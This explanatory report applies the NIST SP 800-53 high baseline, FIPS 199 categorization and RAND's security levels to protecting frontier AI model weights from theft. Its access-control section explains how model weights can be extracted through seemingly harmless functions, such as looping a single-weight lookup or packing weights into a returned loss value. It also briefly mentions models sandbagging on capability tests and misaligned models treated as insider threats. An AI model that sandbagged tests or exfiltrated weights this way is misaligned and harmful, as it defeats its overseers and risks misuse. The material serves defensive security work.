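# Protecting frontier AI model weights with the NIST SP 800-53 high baseline

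## The federal control catalog and what it would have to protect

NIST Special Publication 800-53 is the US government's catalog of safeguards for computer systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce, has published it since 2005. The current version is the fifth revision, NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). Its companion volume, SP 800-53B, NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), defines three sets of safeguards, called baselines, for systems whose compromise would do limited, serious, or severe to catastrophic harm. The high baseline is the set for systems whose compromise would do severe to catastrophic harm.

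A frontier AI model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Training produces the model's weights, a very large set of learned numbers, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's permission or supervision. RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organization that studied how such a theft might happen, found that besides the weights, a thief would need only the model's architecture, which the thief might infer from the weights, and the computing power to run the model. RAND put the cost of that computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief would avoid the cost of training, which was reportedly $78 million for GPT-4.

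NIST wrote the catalog for all kinds of computing platforms, from cloud services to industrial machinery, not specifically for model weights. Anyone using it to protect weights has to know how its entries work and where the weights are.

### How a control is written

NIST SP 800-53 groups its safeguards, called controls, into 20 families, each with a two-letter code. AC-6, least privilege, is the sixth control in the access control family. Additions that strengthen a control are called enhancements and are numbered in parentheses. For example, AC-6(9) adds logging of privileged functions to AC-6.

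Each entry starts with the control's text, which states what the organization or system must do. A discussion section then explains the control and gives examples without adding requirements, and the related controls and enhancements follow it. Many control texts contain blanks, called parameters, which the organization fills in either with its own value (such as a frequency or a list of roles) or by choosing from a few given options.

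SC-28, protection of information at rest, leaves much for the organization to fill in. Its single sentence requires the organization to protect certain information at rest. The organization chooses confidentiality, integrity or both from a menu, and specifies the information in an open blank. In the control's discussion, NIST explains that information is at rest when it is neither in process nor in transit and sits on a component such as a disk drive or a database. The control has three enhancements. SC-28(1) calls for encryption or other cryptography against disclosure and modification, SC-28(2) for moving information into offline storage, and SC-28(3) for protected storage of cryptographic keys. The moderate and high baselines include SC-28 and SC-28(1), but no baseline includes the other two enhancements.

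An AI developer that fills the open blank in SC-28 with "customer records" can satisfy the control while its model weights are stored unencrypted on a shared drive. If it writes "all stored copies of model weights" instead, the control covers them. Neither wording covers weights that a chip is using, since those are not at rest. Once an organization has filled a blank, NIST treats the value as a permanent part of the control, to be recorded in the system's security plan. Two companies can therefore both truthfully report that they meet SC-28 after promising quite different things, and a reader has to check their security plans to see the difference.

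Control numbers also change between revisions. An older plan may cite MP-4(1) for encrypting stored media, which NIST has since incorporated into SC-28(1), or SA-12 for supply chain protection, which is now a separate family of controls.

### What is in each baseline

An agency chooses a baseline by rating the harm that would result from a loss of confidentiality, of integrity and of availability, then using the highest of the three ratings. Each baseline contains everything in the one below it. SP 800-53B lists their contents in tables but gives no totals. Counting the entries gives 149 for the low baseline (131 controls and 18 enhancements), 287 for the moderate (177 and 110) and 370 for the high (188 and 182).

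| Code | Family | Low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC | Access control | 11 | 39 | 46 |
| AT | Awareness and training | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| AU | Audit and accountability | 10 | 16 | 25 |
| CA | Assessment, authorization and monitoring | 8 | 10 | 14 |
| CM | Configuration management | 9 | 24 | 32 |
| CP | Contingency planning | 6 | 23 | 35 |
| IA | Identification and authentication | 16 | 24 | 26 |
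| IR | Incident response | 7 | 13 | 18 |
| MA | Maintenance | 4 | 9 | 12 |
| MP | Media protection | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| PE | Physical and environmental protection | 10 | 18 | 25 |
| PL | Planning | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| PM | Program management | – | – | – |
| PS | Personnel security | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| PT | Personally identifiable information processing and transparency | – | – | – |
| RA | Risk assessment | 8 | 10 | 11 |
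| SA | System and services acquisition | 9 | 17 | 21 |
| SC | System and communications protection | 10 | 25 | 30 |
| SI | System and information integrity | 6 | 18 | 28 |
| SR | Supply chain risk management | 11 | 12 | 14 |
| | Total | 149 | 287 | 370 |

Two control families are outside all three baselines. The program management controls apply to an organization as a whole, whatever the rating of its systems, and the controls on personal information belong to a separate privacy baseline. PM-12, which calls for an insider threat program, is a program management control, so a company may meet the whole high baseline without having such a program.

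The step from moderate to high adds 83 entries, of which only 11 are controls, including penetration testing (CA-8) and security function isolation (SC-3), and 72 are enhancements. Contingency planning gains the most entries, with 12. NIST lists 15 of the 83 as supporting only availability, meaning they keep a service running through a fire or a power cut. These are at best neutral for protecting weights, and CP-9(5), which requires sending backups to an alternate site, can create one more copy to guard.

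Much of the catalog is in no baseline. AC-4, which governs the flow of information within and between systems, has 30 enhancements in force, and the high baseline includes only one.

This is partly because NIST assumed networked, general-purpose systems with many users, holding information that stays useful for days or weeks, in organizations with the means to carry out the controls. NIST also lists circumstances that the baselines do not address, including insider threats and advanced persistent threats (skilled, well-funded attackers who get into a network and stay there). Where either is present, NIST expects that the organization will probably need additional controls from the catalog. The baselines do include some relevant controls, such as AT-2(2), training on insider threats, which is in even the low baseline. A frontier developer faces both threats, so the 370 entries are only a starting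 point for protecting its weights.

NIST intends the baselines as starting points. An organization may remove controls that don't apply, substitute equivalent ones, inherit some from a provider (the guards at a rented data center, for example) and add others from the rest of the catalog. It has to record a reason for every removal. Organizations with similar systems can share a set of adjustments, called an overlay.

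### Who has to follow it

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act and Office of Management and Budget Circular A-130 require federal information systems to use a minimum set of controls from the catalog. These include systems run by an agency and systems run on its behalf by a contractor or another organization. National security systems have their own guidance. Everyone else may use the catalog voluntarily.

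A private AI developer is therefore bound only where it operates a system for an agency. If it serves a model to a federal department, the rules cover the serving system but apparently not the training cluster, which held the same weights first, unless the cluster is part of the same system. For most of the places where weights exist, then, following the catalog is voluntary.

NIST (2025) issued release 5.2.0, NIST's latest as of August 2026, on 27 August 2025, after an executive order asked for guidance on deploying patches and software updates securely. This minor release added one control, SA-24 (design for cyber resiliency), and two enhancements, SA-15(13) (log format) and SI-2(7) (finding the root causes of flaws). It also revised SI-7(12) (integrity verification). NIST reissued SP 800-53B at the same time without changing the baselines, so none of the three additions is in the high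 baseline. The counts above hold for release 5.2.0.

### Where the weights are

RAND names five environments in which a developer has to protect a model: training, research on trained models, internal use, service to the public over the internet, and installation on another organization's premises. Copies of the weights are held on roughly the following kinds of machines.

During training, the weights are held in the memory of accelerators, the GPUs and similar chips that do the arithmetic. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so the training software spreads it over many, and every training step changes the weights. Because hardware in a large cluster fails regularly, the software also saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, often with the extra data needed to resume the run. A long run can leave many checkpoints behind, and a late one is worth nearly as much to a thief as the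 finished model.

The finished weights go into central storage. Researchers copy them from there to fine-tune, test or compress, and these copies are probably the hardest to keep count of. Each group of serving machines, which answer users' requests, loads a full copy into accelerator memory and may keep another on local disks so it can restart quickly. A popular model runs on many such groups at once, often in several data centers.

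A thief needs only one copy of the weights. RAND lists 38 ways of attacking weights, including targeting additional, less secure copies. Strict control of the central store does little good if the same file is in a researcher's directory under weaker rules.

How big is a copy? Machine learning researchers call each learned number a parameter (the word has nothing to do with the blanks in a control), and the size follows from how many there are and how precisely the file stores them:

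size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with one trillion parameters at 16 bits each takes 10¹² × 16 ÷ 8 = 2 × 10¹² bytes, or 2 terabytes (TB). Developers often round the parameters to fewer bits to make a model cheaper to run, with some loss of quality. At 4 bits, the same model takes 0.5 TB. Checkpoints can be much larger. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, keeps two running averages for every parameter, usually at 32 bits each, which adds 8 TB here. A thief who only wants to run the model doesn't need these averages.

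RAND counts the weights' size as an advantage for the defender, since terabytes are harder to move unnoticed than a description of the architecture, which an engineer can memorize. The advantage seems real but limited, because half a terabyte fits on a pocket-sized drive, and an attacker who can run code next to the weights may be able to compress them first.

### A scale for attackers

Whether any set of controls is enough depends on who is trying to get in. The catalog's ratings of low, moderate and high measure the harm from a loss and say nothing of the attacker's skill. RAND supplies that other scale with five Security Levels, some of which it ties to existing federal standards:

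- SL1 should stop amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers and attackers who try the same trick on everyone.
- SL2 should stop most professional but opportunistic attackers, who make a moderate effort or pick no particular target.
- SL3 should stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders, including disgruntled employees and industrial spies.
- SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, the kind they can carry out more than 100 times a year.
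- SL5 could plausibly stop most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

SL3 is the first level to cover insiders, and SL4 and SL5 cover the most capable state attackers. NIST's baselines largely leave these threats to additional controls. RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

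The levels are based on interviews with about 30 experts, who largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

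## Rating the harm from losing the weights and choosing a baseline

The federal method for choosing a baseline rates the harm a loss would cause, regardless of how likely the loss is. Two short NIST standards describe it. *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), or Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199, covers how to rate information and the systems that hold it. *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (2006), or FIPS 200, reduces those ratings to one level, which determines the baseline.

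### Objectives and levels

The rater considers three security objectives: confidentiality, integrity, and availability. Theft of the weights is a loss of confidentiality, which means unauthorized disclosure of information. A loss of integrity is unauthorized modification, such as planting a backdoor (a hidden behavior that a chosen input triggers). NIST also counts unauthorized destruction as a loss of integrity, so wiping the only copy of the weights belongs in this category. A loss of availability is a disruption of access to information or its use, such as an outage that leaves the weights intact but out of reach.

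For each objective the rater picks one of three levels of impact, which NIST defines by an overall phrase and some examples:

| | Low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall effect | Limited | Serious | Severe or catastrophic |
| Primary functions | Noticeably less effective | Significantly less effective | The organization can't perform one or more of them |
| Damage to assets | Minor | Significant | Major |
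| Financial loss | Minor | Significant | Major |
| Harm to individuals | Minor | Significant, but without loss of life or life-threatening injury | Severe or catastrophic, with loss of life or life-threatening injury |

Any one of the examples is enough, so a major financial loss makes the impact high even if nobody gets hurt. NIST doesn't give dollar figures for "significant" or "major".

The rating should include harm to the people a thief could hurt with the model, as well as harm to the developer. FIPS 199 includes harm to individuals without limiting them to staff or customers, and NIST requires raters to apply the definitions in the context of "the overall national interest". SP 800-53B also lists other organizations and the Nation among those a loss may harm. A rater who considered only the developer could defend a moderate rating, because after a theft the developer still has its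 weights, its service keeps running, and it may have lost little more than a lead over its competitors.

### From information to a system

The result is a security category, abbreviated SC:

SC information type = {(confidentiality, impact), (integrity, impact), (availability, impact)}

In one of NIST's examples, a law enforcement organization rates its investigative files {(confidentiality, HIGH), (integrity, MODERATE), (availability, MODERATE)}.

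Most systems hold several types of information. Under FIPS 199, a system takes the highest value of any type on it, separately for each objective. FIPS 200 then takes a second maximum, across the objectives:

impact level of the system = highest of its three values

A system rated HIGH for any one of confidentiality, integrity or availability is high-impact and needs the high baseline. A moderate-impact system has at least one MODERATE rating and no HIGH, and a low-impact system is rated LOW on all three. NIST requires agencies to determine the impact level before they select controls, which should make it harder to fit the rating to existing protections.

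### A type of information that is not on the list

NIST's guide SP 800-60 saves agencies some of this work. It lists types of information and gives each a provisional rating, which the rater then adjusts. The list dates from 2008, is organized around the work of government agencies, and has no entry for model weights. NIST circulated a working draft of a new edition, *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Systems to Security Categories* (2024), mainly to improve how it handles privacy. The old list is still in use, and NIST has newly released it as a dataset, according to the slides for its *Federal Cybersecurity and Privacy Professionals Forum* (2026).

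FIPS 199 gives "proprietary" information as an example of an information type, and model weights could be classified that way. A price list could be too, so the label doesn't help in rating the harm from losing the weights.

The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS) sets the rules for the government's national security systems. Under its *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (CNSSI 1253, 2022), an organization that can't find its information type documents a new one, using the method in the first volume of SP 800-60. A developer can do the same for "model weights", but it would have no provisional rating to start from and would have to justify its rating by the consequences of a loss.

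Capability evaluations are the most direct evidence of the harm that stolen weights could cause. They measure how much a model can help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon, for example. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) recommends red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, to find dangerous capabilities. Its factors for severe or catastrophic harm include misuse for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control over the model. If tests show that a model would substantially help someone trying to kill people, a HIGH rating for confidentiality follows almost directly from the definition.

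The tests have to cover the model as a thief could run it, without the developer's filters or monitoring and possibly retrained until it stops refusing. Results for the product with its safeguards in place may therefore understate the harm.

A reassuring test result is also weaker evidence than an alarming one, because testers may fail to draw out an ability the model has. Barrett and colleagues list "sandbagging", where a model underperforms on tests for hazardous capabilities, as a risk. A model still in training may have no test results at all. Under FIPS 199, the rater judges what harm a loss "could be expected" to cause, so the rater can reasonably rely on a forecast from the previous model's results and the planned size of the training run.

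Replacement cost is a poor measure of the harm from theft, since the developer still has the weights and has nothing to replace. The cost of training is closer to what the thief saves. It is directly relevant to a loss of integrity, where an intruder might destroy every copy, though a sum that would be a major loss to a start-up could be bearable for a large company.

Misuse potential depends on both the model's abilities and what other models are publicly available. If anyone can already download an equally capable model, a theft adds little danger to the public, though it may still seriously harm the developer. This comparison changes as other developers publish their models, so a rating needs a date and a review, which may raise or lower it.

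### Three worked cases

Take first a late checkpoint from a frontier training run, some months before release:

SC unreleased checkpoint = {(confidentiality, HIGH), (integrity, HIGH), (availability, LOW)}

The developer expects this model to be more capable than anything on the market and hasn't finished testing it, so it can't rule out the worst misuse. That supports rating confidentiality HIGH. Integrity is also HIGH because whatever an intruder plants in the checkpoint may carry over into the finished model, and Barrett and colleagues raise the possibility that removing backdoors is intractable. Availability is LOW because no customer depends on the checkpoint and the training software already allows for machines that fail. A rater might prefer MODERATE for availability because idle accelerators are expensive, but the baseline would still be high.

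The second case is a proprietary frontier model in public service:

SC deployed weights = {(confidentiality, HIGH), (integrity, HIGH), (availability, MODERATE)}

The public can already use this model, but only behind refusals and filters, and the developer can close customers' accounts. A thief could use it without these restrictions. If evaluations of the unguarded model suggest it could be put to deadly misuse, confidentiality stays HIGH after release. For a small or dated proprietary model, a theft might do little harm beyond costing the developer money, and MODERATE would be a reasonable rating. Integrity is HIGH because a tampered model could mislead a very large number of people before anyone noticed.

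Availability is the hardest to rate. Serving the model is one of the developer's primary functions, and losing a primary function altogether meets the definition of HIGH. But the weights are on many groups of machines in several data centers, so losing one group slows the service without stopping it. A developer whose customers include hospitals or emergency services may need a higher rating.

The third case is a model whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download:

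SC published weights = {(confidentiality, NA), (integrity, MODERATE), (availability, LOW)}

NA means "not applicable". NIST allows it only for confidentiality, and gives the example of public information on a web server. Published weights qualify because disclosing them again would change nothing, even if the model is harmful. Integrity still matters because an intruder who replaces the file on the developer's server would affect everyone who downloads it afterwards. Availability is LOW because other people have copies.

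The server itself can't have an NA:

SC download server = {(confidentiality, LOW), (integrity, MODERATE), (availability, LOW)}

Every system must protect its own passwords, keys and settings, so NIST sets LOW as the minimum confidentiality rating for a system, though some systems may need a higher one. In NIST's example of a power plant, the sensor data is rated NA for confidentiality and the office paperwork LOW, which makes the control system LOW. The managers then raise the system to MODERATE, because disclosure of its own information would do more harm than a LOW rating implies. The same argument applies to a download server that holds the key for signing releases. Whether its confidentiality is rated LOW or MODERATE, this server is moderate-impact and takes the moderate baseline.

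The NA rating covers only the files the developer published. Unpublished checkpoints, a version without safety training and the next model are still secret. Storing any of them on the download server may raise the server's confidentiality rating to HIGH.

### Two objections to the scale

The scale has nothing above HIGH. A breach that leaves an agency unable to carry out one of its main functions rates HIGH, and so does the theft of a model that could help someone build a weapon and kill a million people. Both systems get the same 370 baseline entries, so the rating doesn't call for stronger protection for the model than for the agency.

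A second objection to the highest-value rule is that the label "high-impact" doesn't show which objective drives it. A system with public data that must never go down and a system with a secret that must never get out both receive the same label. NIST defends the rule on the grounds that the objectives depend on each other, so compromising one usually affects the others. This is partly right for weights. An intruder who alters the access-control software (a loss of integrity) can then copy the weights. The dependence is weaker in the other direction, because a thief can copy a model and leave it intact and running.

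CNSS answers the second objection fairly directly. It still takes the maximum rating within each objective but no longer takes the maximum across objectives, so the checkpoint above would be rated H-H-L. CNSS also ties each control in its baselines to the objectives it serves, so such a system draws on the high column for confidentiality and the low column for availability. For instance, SC-12(1) keeps information available when users lose their encryption keys, often by storing spare keys. NIST's high baseline includes it for every system, but CNSS selects it only where availability is high, so the checkpoint's owner wouldn't have to create and guard spare keys.

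NIST's rules allow something similar. Under SP 800-53B, an organization may downgrade a control that supports only one or two security objectives to the level at which those objectives were originally rated, provided that a risk assessment supports the change and that it does not weaken protection of the system's security-relevant information. Both schemes rate confidentiality, integrity and availability separately, so anyone judging a developer should ask for all three ratings and the reasoning behind them.

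CNSS helps less with the first objection because its scale also stops at high, but its baselines are stronger. CNSS assumes that insider threats exist and that advanced persistent threats may already be inside, while NIST leaves both to additional controls. CNSS therefore requires SC-7(10), which covers preventing exfiltration, at every level of confidentiality, whereas NIST's high baseline omits it. CNSS also sets parameters that NIST leaves open. For SC-28, it specifies the confidentiality and integrity of "all information", so an organization couldn't satisfy the control by protecting only customer records.

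CNSS describes these additions as a minimum against such threats and expects organizations to add overlays for special cases such as classified information. The objection therefore applies to the rating but not to the whole method. A HIGH rating sets the minimum a developer should do, and protection proportionate to a mass-casualty harm has to come from an overlay or from controls the developer adds itself.

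### The moderate assumption in NIST's draft AI overlay

In January, NIST (2026) issued a draft outline of an overlay for organizations that use predictive AI, part of a planned series on AI systems. NIST assumes in it that the AI systems are moderate-impact and that the organization already has the moderate baseline in place. It asked for comments on these assumptions and intends to revisit them.

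Moderate seems a fair assumption for the two uses in the draft, predicting equipment failures and screening résumés. But NIST makes that assumption in the overview for the whole series, which is to include a volume for AI developers. For frontier weights, it would leave out most of the 83 entries that the high baseline adds to the moderate one. The draft's incomplete list of additions includes a few of them, such as penetration testing (CA-8), but not security function isolation (SC-3). FIPS 199 also defines moderate harm to exclude loss of life, so a developer whose own tests point to deadly misuse can't consistently assume that level.

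The draft includes SC-7(10), an enhancement beyond the high baseline, but applies it only to deployment and maintenance, on the ground that the impact of exfiltration "may be lower during development and training activities". That reasoning is nearly backwards for a frontier developer, because late checkpoints are valuable to a thief and the developer may know less about their capabilities than about those of the finished model.

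### Drawing the system boundary

A rating applies to a system, so a developer can weaken its effect without changing the rating by defining the system too narrowly. Suppose the security plan covers the central weight store and the serving machines, but researchers have copied the weights to a separate cluster for compression experiments, and the company treats that cluster as an ordinary office system. Even if the plan is accurate and the rating is HIGH, a thief can steal the weights from the research cluster.

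FIPS 199 closes this gap if the rater applies it literally. A system's rating depends on the information it holds, regardless of the system's purpose. If the research cluster holds test results rated LOW and one copy of the weights rated HIGH for confidentiality, the cluster is rated HIGH. The developer may include the cluster in the main system or give it its own plan, but can't rate it MODERATE while it holds that copy.

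The developer can start by listing every place that stores, processes or transmits weights, including backups, compressed versions, fine-tuned versions and the pieces of a model spread over many accelerators. The pieces count because the cluster holds the whole model, even though a single accelerator might not hold enough to be useful. The developer then adds the machines that could give someone access to a copy. NIST requires password files, routing tables and key-management information to be protected at the same level as the most sensitive data on the system. This brings the login service and the key server into the system, and the same reasoning applies to the job scheduler if it can start programs on machines that hold weights. The system also includes people, because the FIPS 200 definition of an information system covers personnel as well as equipment.

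Rented machines need the same treatment. Under CNSS's rules, the owner of the information sets its impact level, and the organization running the system has to use a rating consistent with that level, even if the owner works elsewhere. A private developer could write that rule into its contract with a cloud provider. Under NIST's draft, threat modeling should likewise be consistent whether training happens inside the boundary, in a separate development group or at an outside vendor.

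A wide boundary that puts every research machine under the high baseline would slow down a lot of ordinary work, and managers would be tempted to rate the cluster moderate instead. But CNSS forbids changing a rating to justify stricter or looser controls. The developer can adjust individual controls and record why, or it can take the weights off the cluster. With the weights removed, researchers might send their experiments to a weight enclave, an isolated group of machines that alone have direct access to the weights, and get back only the results. The research cluster could then have a lower rating, if nothing else on it needs the higher one.

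An outsider can check the boundary by picking any copy of the weights and asking which security plan covers it. According to NIST's *Developing Security, Privacy, and Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Plans for Systems* (2025), these plans record a system's components, data flows and operating environments, so they should make this check possible. If no plan covers the copy, the developer has drawn the boundary in the wrong place.

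## Deciding which people and programs may touch the weights

The access control (AC), identification and authentication (IA) and personnel security (PS) families cover who and what inside the boundary may use the weights. At the high baseline, they give a developer most of what it needs to keep a list of accounts, enforce that list and screen the people who hold the accounts. They do much less to limit what an authorized person can take away, although RAND counts insiders among the biggest risks to a system at SL2.

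### Accounts and permissions

Account management (AC-2) comes first because the other controls act on accounts. The organization decides which types of account to allow and assigns managers for them. It approves each new account, records its privileges, reviews it at a set frequency, and closes it when the owner leaves or no longer needs it. The high baseline includes eight enhancements to AC-2. Six are also in the moderate baseline, including AC-2(3), which requires the system to disable expired and inactive accounts. The other two are AC-2(11), which restricts when or how particular accounts may be used, and AC-2(12), which requires monitoring accounts for atypical use.

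A developer could use AC-2(11) to limit a researcher's account on a checkpoint store to the weeks of one project. Under RAND's similar SL3 rule, nobody has persistent access, and permissions lapse unless someone renews them. A training job needs an account only while the run lasts. On a serving fleet, atypical use should be fairly easy to define because the same program does the same thing all day. For example, an account that normally loads one model at one site would not need to fetch another model.

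Access enforcement (AC-3) requires the system to enforce the approved permissions, both for people and for programs acting on their behalf. Programs matter most on a training cluster, where a researcher usually reaches the weights by submitting a job to a scheduler, which may run the program under an account other than the researcher's. If the scheduler doesn't check that the researcher may use the weights the job will load, anyone who can submit a job gets that job's access to the weights. The checkpoint store must also check each request for a run's files, including requests from serving machines.

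Separation of duties (AC-5), which is in the moderate and high baselines, requires the organization to decide which duties must be split between people and to set permissions to match. In NIST's example, the people who administer access don't also administer the audit functions. For weights, the person who grants access to the checkpoint store shouldn't also use it, and the author of a training job shouldn't approve its code for the cluster. The engineer who deploys a model to the serving fleet shouldn't review the fleet's logs.

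Least privilege (AC-6) limits people and programs to the access their tasks require. A training job has to read the checkpoint it resumes from and write new ones, but it doesn't have to list other teams' runs. A serving process only has to load one release, so it doesn't need write access to the store. The store's administrators can replace disks and set quotas without access to the decrypted files. The high baseline includes seven enhancements to AC-6, and all but AC-6(3) are also in the moderate baseline. AC-6(3) allows privileged commands over a network only for compelling operational needs, which the organization has to record.

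### Why read access is the wrong unit

File permissions are usually read, write and execute. For weights, "read" is too coarse, since anyone who can read the file can copy it. Replacing read access with access through a program doesn't necessarily prevent copying. RAND gives the example of seemingly harmless code that returns a single weight by its position in the file, which someone can run in a loop until it has returned every weight.

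RAND's second example is code that runs the model with an arbitrary loss function and returns the loss. A loss function is the score that training tries to reduce, and it normally measures how wrong the model's predictions are. But if the user may supply any function of the weights w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, nothing stops the user from choosing

loss = w₁

and the "loss" that comes back is the first weight. The user can also pack several weights into one answer. If the developer has rounded each weight to 4 bits, so that it is a whole number from 0 to 15, then

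loss = w₁ + 16w₂ + 256w₃ + …

returns as many weights as the number has room for, which is 12 if it has 48 bits of precision. An access list would show only that a researcher had permission to compute losses.

A useful permission for weights therefore has to specify which functions a person may run and how much output may leave the system. A later RAND list of controls for model weights recommends restricting access by role and privilege, but this doesn't limit what people with access can take out. The closest control in the NIST catalog is AC-3(3), mandatory access control, which lets the system stop someone who may see information from passing it on, but no baseline includes it. Even with AC-3(3), the developer would have to recognize weights hidden in an ordinary-looking result.

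### RAND's three interfaces

Under RAND's SL3, nobody has direct read access to any copy of the weights. Authorized users work through a software interface that makes the weights hard to copy. RAND offers three options for this, and a developer can use different ones for different work.

Under alternative A, the security team reviews a small set of functions and certifies that they are hard to abuse to extract the weights. Customers get a function that accepts text and returns the model's output. For fine-tuning, RAND suggests two more functions, open only to trusted researchers. One accepts the input as vectors of numbers and returns the outputs of the model's last layer. The other accepts gradients for that layer (how much a change in each output would affect the loss) and returns the gradients for the inputs. Researchers can then compute any loss that depends only on those outputs on their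 own machines, without running their code on the machines that hold the weights.

Alternative A allows only work for which someone has already written and reviewed a function. A researcher can't examine the values in the middle layers, compress the weights in a new way or change the architecture. The first restriction especially hinders interpretability, the study of how a model computes its answers. Each new function requires a security review, and researchers must wait for it.

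Alternative B allows any code to run, but only in a secure environment that caps the total output. RAND's example is a server with one interface that only takes in code and data and another that returns at most 400 kilobytes an hour. Researchers can do interpretability work if the analysis runs on the server and only the findings leave. The cap prevents them from taking bulky data away for later study. If one layer of a model produces 10,000 16-bit values per token, each token takes up 20 kilobytes, so the hourly limit covers 20 tokens. Researchers would have to decide in advance what to summarize. RAND expects that developers may need new tools to keep people from using up their quota by accident.

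Alternative C is a computer or network in a closed room, with no outside connections. Engineers may run any code and see unlimited output, but no storage device or other electronics may enter or leave. This suits debugging and exploratory research. Engineers can't work remotely, use online tools or take home more than they can remember or put on paper. RAND considers the approach promising for work that needs the most flexibility, but expensive and hard to scale, and warns that checking people for digital devices may become harder.

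According to RAND, popular debugging and interpretability software satisfies none of the three because it gives full access to the weights. A team could probably run it unchanged in the isolated room, but would have to rebuild it around reviewed functions or capped output to use it anywhere else.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft overlay on SP 800-53 for developers that want to reach SL5, goes further. It puts all work that needs direct access to the weights, including interpretability, inside weight enclaves, and it bans interactive coding there. Every program has to pass testing and receive a cryptographic signature before it runs. A researcher who wants to follow up on something odd would have to write a new program and send it through the same process. That seems a heavy burden on exploratory work, and RAND's isolated room avoids it.

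### How many people

RAND also caps the number of people at SL3:

- 100 people may run arbitrary code with limited output.
- 50 may use an isolated network with direct access.
- 20 may make copies of the weights.

No third-party service may access the weights. Each full copy, for example one for a new data center, needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. The approval sets the number of copies in advance.

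The numbers are rough. Elsewhere RAND suggests a limit of 50 accounts with an output quota, which is hard to reconcile with the figure of 100 people. Some of its experts held that weights can't be secure unless the number of authorized people falls to the low tens, while others thought such a deep cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND argues that tighter interfaces ease the trade-off, because people who can't copy the weights add less risk.

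A simple calculation shows why the number matters. Suppose each of n people could copy the weights alone, and each has an independent probability p of giving in to a bribe or a threat. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1 percent, an invented figure, the chance is 18 percent for 20 people and 63 percent for 100.

### Remote access and login

AC-17 covers remote access, which means access over an external network such as the internet. The organization must set rules for each type of remote access it allows and authorize each type before it is used. Both the moderate and high baselines add the same four enhancements, which require the organization to monitor and control remote connections, encrypt them, route them through managed access points and limit remote privileged commands to documented needs.

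Under AC-17, the organization decides which remote access to allow. A developer could let researchers submit and monitor training jobs from home, give on-call engineers only enough remote access to restart the machines that serve the model, and allow no remote access to the checkpoint store. RAND permits remote work with weights at SL2 through a virtual private network. At SL5, it allows external connections to the isolated network only for production-critical uses and requires everyone else to work in person.

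The main login control, IA-2, requires a unique identity for each user and ties it to the programs that act for that user. Even the low baseline requires multifactor login for both ordinary and privileged accounts. The high baseline adds only IA-2(5) to these login requirements, which makes people log in as themselves before using a shared account. This is useful on research clusters, where a team may share one account for its experiments. IA-2(12) concerns the identity cards of federal staff, so a private developer can usually drop it and record why.

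A code from a phone app may satisfy IA-2, which doesn't specify the second factor. RAND accepts such codes only at SL1, since slightly more advanced trickery defeats them. From SL2 up, it requires hardware security keys for sensitive interactions with the weights. Users present the key either for each interaction or whenever a short period, such as 60 seconds, has passed since their last login. A developer can write that rule into the blank in IA-11 (re-authentication), which is also in the high baseline.

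A person can touch a hardware security key before opening the checkpoint store, but a training job that restarts automatically or a serving machine that reloads the weights after a crash cannot.

### Programs, emergency accounts and AI agents

Programs that touch the weights use service accounts, which belong to software instead of a person. AC-2, AC-3 and AC-6 all apply to these accounts, but the high baseline omits IA-9, which requires services to identify and authenticate themselves before they communicate, and IA-5(7), which bars storing unencrypted passwords and keys inside programs. Without IA-5(7), a developer could restrict every researcher's account and still leave the serving fleet's key in a configuration file that hundreds of engineers can read.

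A developer should give each training run and each serving site its own account, a named human owner, and credentials that expire quickly. The system can issue those credentials only to machines that prove their identity and software state, a process called attestation.

Emergency accounts let staff act when the normal route is broken. NIST allows their activation to bypass the usual approvals, and AC-2(2), in the moderate and high baselines, requires the system to remove or disable them automatically after a set time. Most emergencies on a serving fleet concern availability, and an engineer can restart machines or return to an earlier release without exporting anything, so the developer can give emergency accounts no permission to copy the weights. Under RAND's stricter SL5 measures, staff may not break a security rule even to restore a service that is down, and a lost key to the weights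 cannot be recovered.

AI agents are programs that carry out multistep tasks, often with a person's login. An agent that runs in a researcher's session has all of the researcher's privileges, including those its task doesn't need. AC-6 already covers programs acting for users, so the developer can require a separate account with fewer privileges for each agent. AC-6(8), an enhancement that no baseline includes, keeps chosen software from running with higher privileges than its user. It would still allow an agent the same privileges as its user, though an agent often needs fewer.

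Agents also undermine per-person limits, because one researcher may run a thousand agents, each with its own output quota. A thief could combine the output of all of them, so agents should draw on their operator's quota. An agent also shouldn't be able to give the second approval for its operator's request. Thiergart and colleagues confine experiments run by AI models to restricted environments outside the weight enclaves, and they classify misaligned models as an insider threat.

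### Screening people

PS-3 requires an organization to screen people before giving them access and to rescreen them under conditions and at a frequency it chooses. The requirement is the same in all three baselines. A company could meet it with a brief criminal-records check at hiring and a rescreening rule that rarely applies.

Screening has to cover everyone who can reach the weights, including the store's administrators, the engineers who can change a training job and the staff on call for the serving fleet. The high baseline also includes PS-2, which requires a risk rating for every position. Thiergart and colleagues use it to sort positions into five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access (SenL-1) to custodians of the weights (SenL-5). Under their scheme, everyone fills in a disclosure form modeled on the US security clearance form, and people in the top two levels are interviewed,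 along with their references. People are rescreened every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest, or sooner if they move to a more sensitive role or monitoring raises a concern.

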